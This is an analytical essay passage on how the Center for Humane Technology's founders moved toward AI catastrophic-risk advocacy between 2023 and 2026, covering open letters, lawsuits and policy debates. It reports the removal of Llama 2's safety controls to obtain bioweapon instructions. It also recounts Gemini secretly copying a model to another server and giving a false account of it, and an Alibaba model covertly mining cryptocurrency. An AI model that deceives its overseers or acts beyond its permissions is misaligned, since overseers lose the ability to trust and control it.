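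Commercial interest is a weak explanation for the whole list of signatories, though. Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely, and most of the professors who signed had no AI model to sell. Harris and Raskin also worked for nonprofits. The objection is stronger as a warning about how others could use the statement. Because the statement proposes no remedy, anyone could present their own plan as the answer to the signatories' concern, and OpenAI had just published a plan. Independent signatories gave up any say in which remedy their names would be used to support.

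### Present harms

The other main objection was that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes. Eight days before the release, Fortune (2023) quoted Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, on fears that language models might begin to think for themselves. She said this idea "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". Companies can then blame the technology for what they chose to build, while real harms go unattended. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote that paper, made a similar complaint about the statement itself. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists some of the harms critics had in mind, including exploited labour, stolen data and the heavy use of natural resources.

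The philosopher Émile Torres went further and, like Gebru, linked the statement to TESCREAL, their acronym for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good by calculation) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). This link may help to explain why some signatories care so much about extinction, but a belief can be true whatever movement it comes from. The label also fits Harris and Raskin poorly, since their concern about technology began with phones and social media.

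Lazar and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument about priorities. They argued that if the signatories thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, then more urgent problems, such as inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments, should come first. Schneier agreed with the second point.

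The argument leaves out a third possibility, that a danger may be some years away and still take years to prepare for. Hendrycks made this case in the press release, saying that pandemics had not been on the public's mind before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also said that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether the statement might take attention from climate change. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

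Hendrycks is right that a government can have some people work on fraud and others on loss of control, but public attention is harder to divide, as Harris and Raskin had argued for years about social media. The headlines that Schneier collected were about extinction. Meyer worried that AI would damage society gradually, as social media had damaged social bonds and young people's mental health, and he complained that the statement "doesn’t even go there". Harris and Raskin had devoted much of the AI Dilemma talk to that worry, but the statement they signed doesn't mention it.

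## How close the Center came to catastrophic-risk advocates, 2023 to 2026

The extinction statement did not commit its signatories to any measure, so the Center for Humane Technology still had to decide what to work on. For the next two years, most of its policy and legal work concerned products already in use. By 2026 its founders also spoke regularly about AI escaping human control. That is the main fear of many *catastrophic-risk advocates*, the people and organisations most concerned that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control.

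### Politicians and courts

On 20 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Harris and several other experts met President Joe Biden in San Francisco. NPR's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as a discussion of AI regulation. The guests were not mainly people who feared extinction, and included Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in facial recognition, and Jim Steyer, who runs a children's advocacy group.

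On 13 September, Harris attended the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where company heads and outside experts briefed senators. In *The race no one can win*, a mid-2026 interview on the Masters of Scale podcast, Raskin says he was there too, sitting across the table from Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads. He remembers thinking that, of those present, only he and Harris understood both the technology and the incentives and had seen it all happen before. That is unfair to guests such as Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI systems for harm.

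The Washington Post reported that Harris told the forum about a test of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download. He said his team had removed its safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that such information was already on the internet. The product was already public, but the feared result was mass death, so catastrophic-risk advocates could have used the same example. The example also supported the Center's original request better than voice cloning had, because Meta could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

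The Center's main policy proposal was about liability. In September 2024 it published a framework much broader than Raskin's earlier suggestion about leaked models. The law would treat AI systems as products, and their developers would owe a duty of care to the people affected. Liability works by making harm expensive, which requires a victim who can sue and a company that can pay, so it would be useless after an extinction. It could still reduce the risk of one indirectly, since a company that has to pay for small failures has a reason to look for large ones. The pause letter had also called for liability.

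The lawsuits were even further from the takeover scenario, and a person could think a court should hear them without having a view on superintelligence. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The Center gave her lawyers expert advice. It also provided technical expertise in the case that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025. Both families allege that a chatbot contributed to their son's suicide. The cases concern the kind of product Harris and Raskin had warned about in the AI Dilemma talk, where they said companies would compete to make their chatbots a user's closest companion.

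### Three later appeals

The founders continued to sign appeals. Raskin signed one by Encode AI, a youth-led group, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Kate Crawford, who co-founded an institute known for its work on present harms.

The organisations behind the two 2023 documents also backed new ones. The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025 and promoted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticises the AI company Anthropic, in November 2026.

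| Appeal | Main point | Harris | Raskin | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Signed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles, from human control to child protection | Endorsed | Absent from the list in May 2026 | Endorsed |
| The MisAnthropic Statement | Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" | Signed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

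The Center endorsed the declaration as an organisation, so Raskin's absence from it does not mean that he disagreed. Its endorsement is stronger evidence of the Center's position than anything from 2023, when Harris and Raskin appear to have signed as individuals.

The superintelligence statement calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. This would rule out the fast research that Harris had defended in March 2023, at least on the most powerful systems. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter, the ban has no fixed end date, but it is narrower because it would not cover ordinary AI.

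Harris gave his reasons in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He argued that neither the United States nor China would win by building something far smarter than themselves that they could not control. As evidence that the two countries could cooperate, he cited the Chinese president's request for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. In 2023 he had answered the China objection differently, saying that the United States would lose by releasing AI so carelessly that its society fell apart. His new answer, that both countries would lose because the AI itself was uncontrollable, was one that catastrophic-risk advocates had long given.

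Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought the statement counterproductive. Mowshowitz reports that Ball could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until superintelligence was shown to be safe, and that he feared what a global body with the power to enforce the ban might become. Others replied that people can agree on a goal before they settle the details, as campaigners against child labour did. That is a fair defence of signing, but it does not make the ban easier to enforce. Ball's objection is especially awkward for the Center because Raskin himself warns that confining AI to a few companies or governments could lead to permanent surveillance states.

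The Pro-Human AI Declaration combines demands that were separate in 2023. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and opposes systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. It also calls for chatbots to be tested before release, as drugs are, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and for developers to be liable for defects. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control would need independent review before anyone developed them. This position is more coherent than the one Harris and Raskin held in 2023, because it applies the talk's check before release to chatbots' effects on users and the pause letter's check before training to systems that might be hard to control.

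The declaration's breadth makes it harder to tell what any one supporter cares about most. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes a coalition of faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions, progressive organisations and AI experts. The endorsing organisations include Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt, and the American Federation of Teachers. Individual supporters include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Megan Garcia. A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe and 73% favoured protecting children from manipulative AI. A group could join for either reason, and the Center's record suggests that it had both.

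### Self-improving AI moves to the centre of the argument

The clearest change is in how Raskin explains the race among companies. He set aside the prospect of an AI that makes itself smarter than people in the AI Dilemma talk, but in the Masters of Scale interview he said the companies were racing to build one.

Raskin says that a company that automates coding can then automate the work of an AI researcher. Automated researchers build better AI, which makes better researchers, and the cycle speeds up. The first company to get there might gain a large enough lead to hack its rivals, shut down their AI systems and dominate weapons development. Raskin thinks this explains why the companies all chose to automate programming first. He repeats, almost word for word, his 2023 line about AI making better AI, but he now uses it to explain why nobody will slow down, rather than as one striking fact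 among many.

He also says he used to roll his eyes when researchers talked about AI systems colluding against humanity, but that two recent incidents changed his mind. In one, researchers placed a smaller AI model among a computer's files and asked Google's Gemini to clean them up. Gemini secretly copied the model to another server and gave a false account of what it had done. In the other, an AI that the Chinese company Alibaba was still training opened a hidden connection to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security staff first thought the activity came from a hacker.

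The Alibaba case is relevant to the disagreement between the talk and the pause letter. By Raskin's account, the system caused trouble before its training was complete, so slower deployment would not have prevented it. The Gemini case is weaker evidence, because the researchers set up the situation as a test. The two incidents give Raskin a reason for changing his mind that he did not have in March 2023, when he and Harris relied heavily on a survey of other people's forecasts, though neither incident shows that an AI could take over the world.

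Some of his other evidence is much harder to check. He says that people inside the companies expect a sufficiently capable AI to escape, and that they plan to get as close to that point as possible, use their lead to stop everyone else, and then halt. He calls this the "Mission Impossible plan". He may be accurately reporting what some insiders told him, but he does not name them, just as Harris did not name the people behind the "Oppenheimer" call.

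Takeover is still only part of what worries Raskin. When the interviewer, Bob Safian, suggested that he was not necessarily talking about robots taking over, Raskin described two other dangers. If everyone has powerful AI, he said, some people will use it to attack hospitals and water systems or to create diseases. If only a few have it, they will accumulate wealth and power that nobody can take back. He also warned of an "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that live off oil and neglect their people. A government that gets its income from AI would have little reason to educate citizens whose work it no longer needs. Many of the remedies he listed were economic, including employment insurance, taxes on AI computing and a share in AI companies for every person.

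Harris discussed similar topics in 2026. In February, *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) reported his warning about what unchecked AI might do to employment. In April he gave the podcaster Chris Williamson a long interview, which The Singju Post introduces as a conversation about existential risks. They discussed the need for government to improve as quickly as the technology, and reports that heads of AI companies were building bunkers. Harris had become willing to make existential risk the subject of an interview, but he still discussed other subjects.

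Both men also appear in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Raskin promotes it for the reason he gave in 2023 for wanting a national broadcast about AI. He believes *The Day After* helped bring about nuclear arms control because everyone saw the same frightening picture and knew that others had seen it. He told Safian that the president of Iceland had offered to help after somebody sent *The AI Doc* to ten influential people, which is a small early success. *The Day After* may be a less helpful precedent than he thinks, though. Ronald Reagan wrote that it depressed him, but his talks with the Soviet Union in Reykjavik came three years later and had many other causes.

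### The slowdown of September 2026 and the statement against Anthropic

By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were making parts of the same argument. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might need only six months to seize control of the internet. OpenAI also promised to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Altman had not signed the pause letter, but his company was now voluntarily doing something close to what it asked for, though without the joint halt by every major laboratory that the letter called for.

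Harris responded by pointing to the companies' staff. In *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026), a news report of 21 September, he says that 1,300 employees of the top laboratories had signed a letter saying "we need to slow down frontier development". He probably meant an open letter from July, which CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* covered at the time. That letter was more cautious than his summary, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. It still helps his case, because more than a thousand insiders had signed an appeal by 2026, whereas in 2023 audiences had to take his word that insiders were worried.

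Two months later, Harris signed the statement against Anthropic as co-founder and president of the Center for Humane Technology. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement was deliberately released when Anthropic was about to go public.

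Raskin had been kinder to Anthropic a few months before. He told Masters of Scale that the laboratories really differed, and counted Amodei among the leaders who would slow down if others did. He praised Anthropic for refusing to let its tools be used for mass domestic surveillance. But he also said that it was racing, and that people in Silicon Valley talk themselves into racing because they think their values are better than everyone else's. The statement similarly criticizes Anthropic's attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". The founders' views are therefore compatible, though a reader who had heard only Raskin's praise might have been surprised that Harris signed.

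The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed. Harris was therefore again on a list with catastrophic-risk advocates, among them Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories also included Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. People could sign because they feared self-improving AI or because they disliked the way Anthropic talks about it. Harris's other statements place him in the first group.

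### The charge of alarmism

A 2023 Daily Beast headline called Harris and his allies social media "panicmongers" who had "pivoted to AI". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article about the AI Dilemma talk, has long criticised technology panics, in which activists and journalists respond to a new invention with exaggerated fear. Critics of these panics observe that the alarm moves on to the next invention before anyone has checked the previous predictions. The Center had spent years explaining how the incentive to attract attention corrupts social media. A nonprofit that depends on public attention has the same incentive to make frightening claims, because they attract attention.

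The founders' own words are evidence for this charge. Raskin told Masters of Scale that "pretty much everything" they had predicted about social media since 2013 had come true. Broad predictions, such as greater polarisation, are easy to count as successes, and researchers still dispute how much social media is to blame. His more specific forecast about AI, that 2024 would be the last human election, has held up poorly. In mid-2026 he was asking listeners to find out which midterm candidates took money from AI companies and to vote against them, which assumes that voters still decide elections. Harris's warning about jobs by 2027 is specific enough for critics to check soon.

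The charge is less convincing as an explanation of everything the Center has done. Raskin's test of the Snapchat chatbot involved a real product, and the families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were not responding to a media panic. The founders also did not have to abandon social media when they took up AI. Raskin noted that a growing number of countries had banned social media for children or promised to do so. These policies show how far governments had come to agree with the Center, although a popular policy can still rest on poor evidence.

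The Center answers that it has been describing the same problem all along. Raskin calls the program behind a social media feed a "baby AI", which companies built while competing for attention. They are now competing to deploy more capable systems, and that pressure leads them to release carelessly designed chatbots to teenagers. It also discourages laboratories from stopping to check whether they can control their next model. Raskin asks whether the incentives behind the race are good or bad, rather than whether AI itself is.

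This explains well why the same people would worry about both dangers, and why Harris could sign calls for a pause, a ban or slower releases without feeling that he had changed sides, since each would ease the race. But it does not show how likely a takeover is. Competition makes companies careless with many products, most of which cannot escape their makers' control. Believing that AI might do so requires evidence about the systems themselves, such as the Alibaba incident, and the Center's experience with social media gives it no special authority on that question.

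In 2026, Raskin also described the race as only partly commercial. He thinks many of the people in charge are driven more by the fear that somebody else will dominate them forever. New rules about advertising or liability would not remove that fear, and governments could have it too. So he also wants countries to negotiate, and suggested to Safian that delegates from a hundred of them spend six weeks locked in a hotel until they agree.
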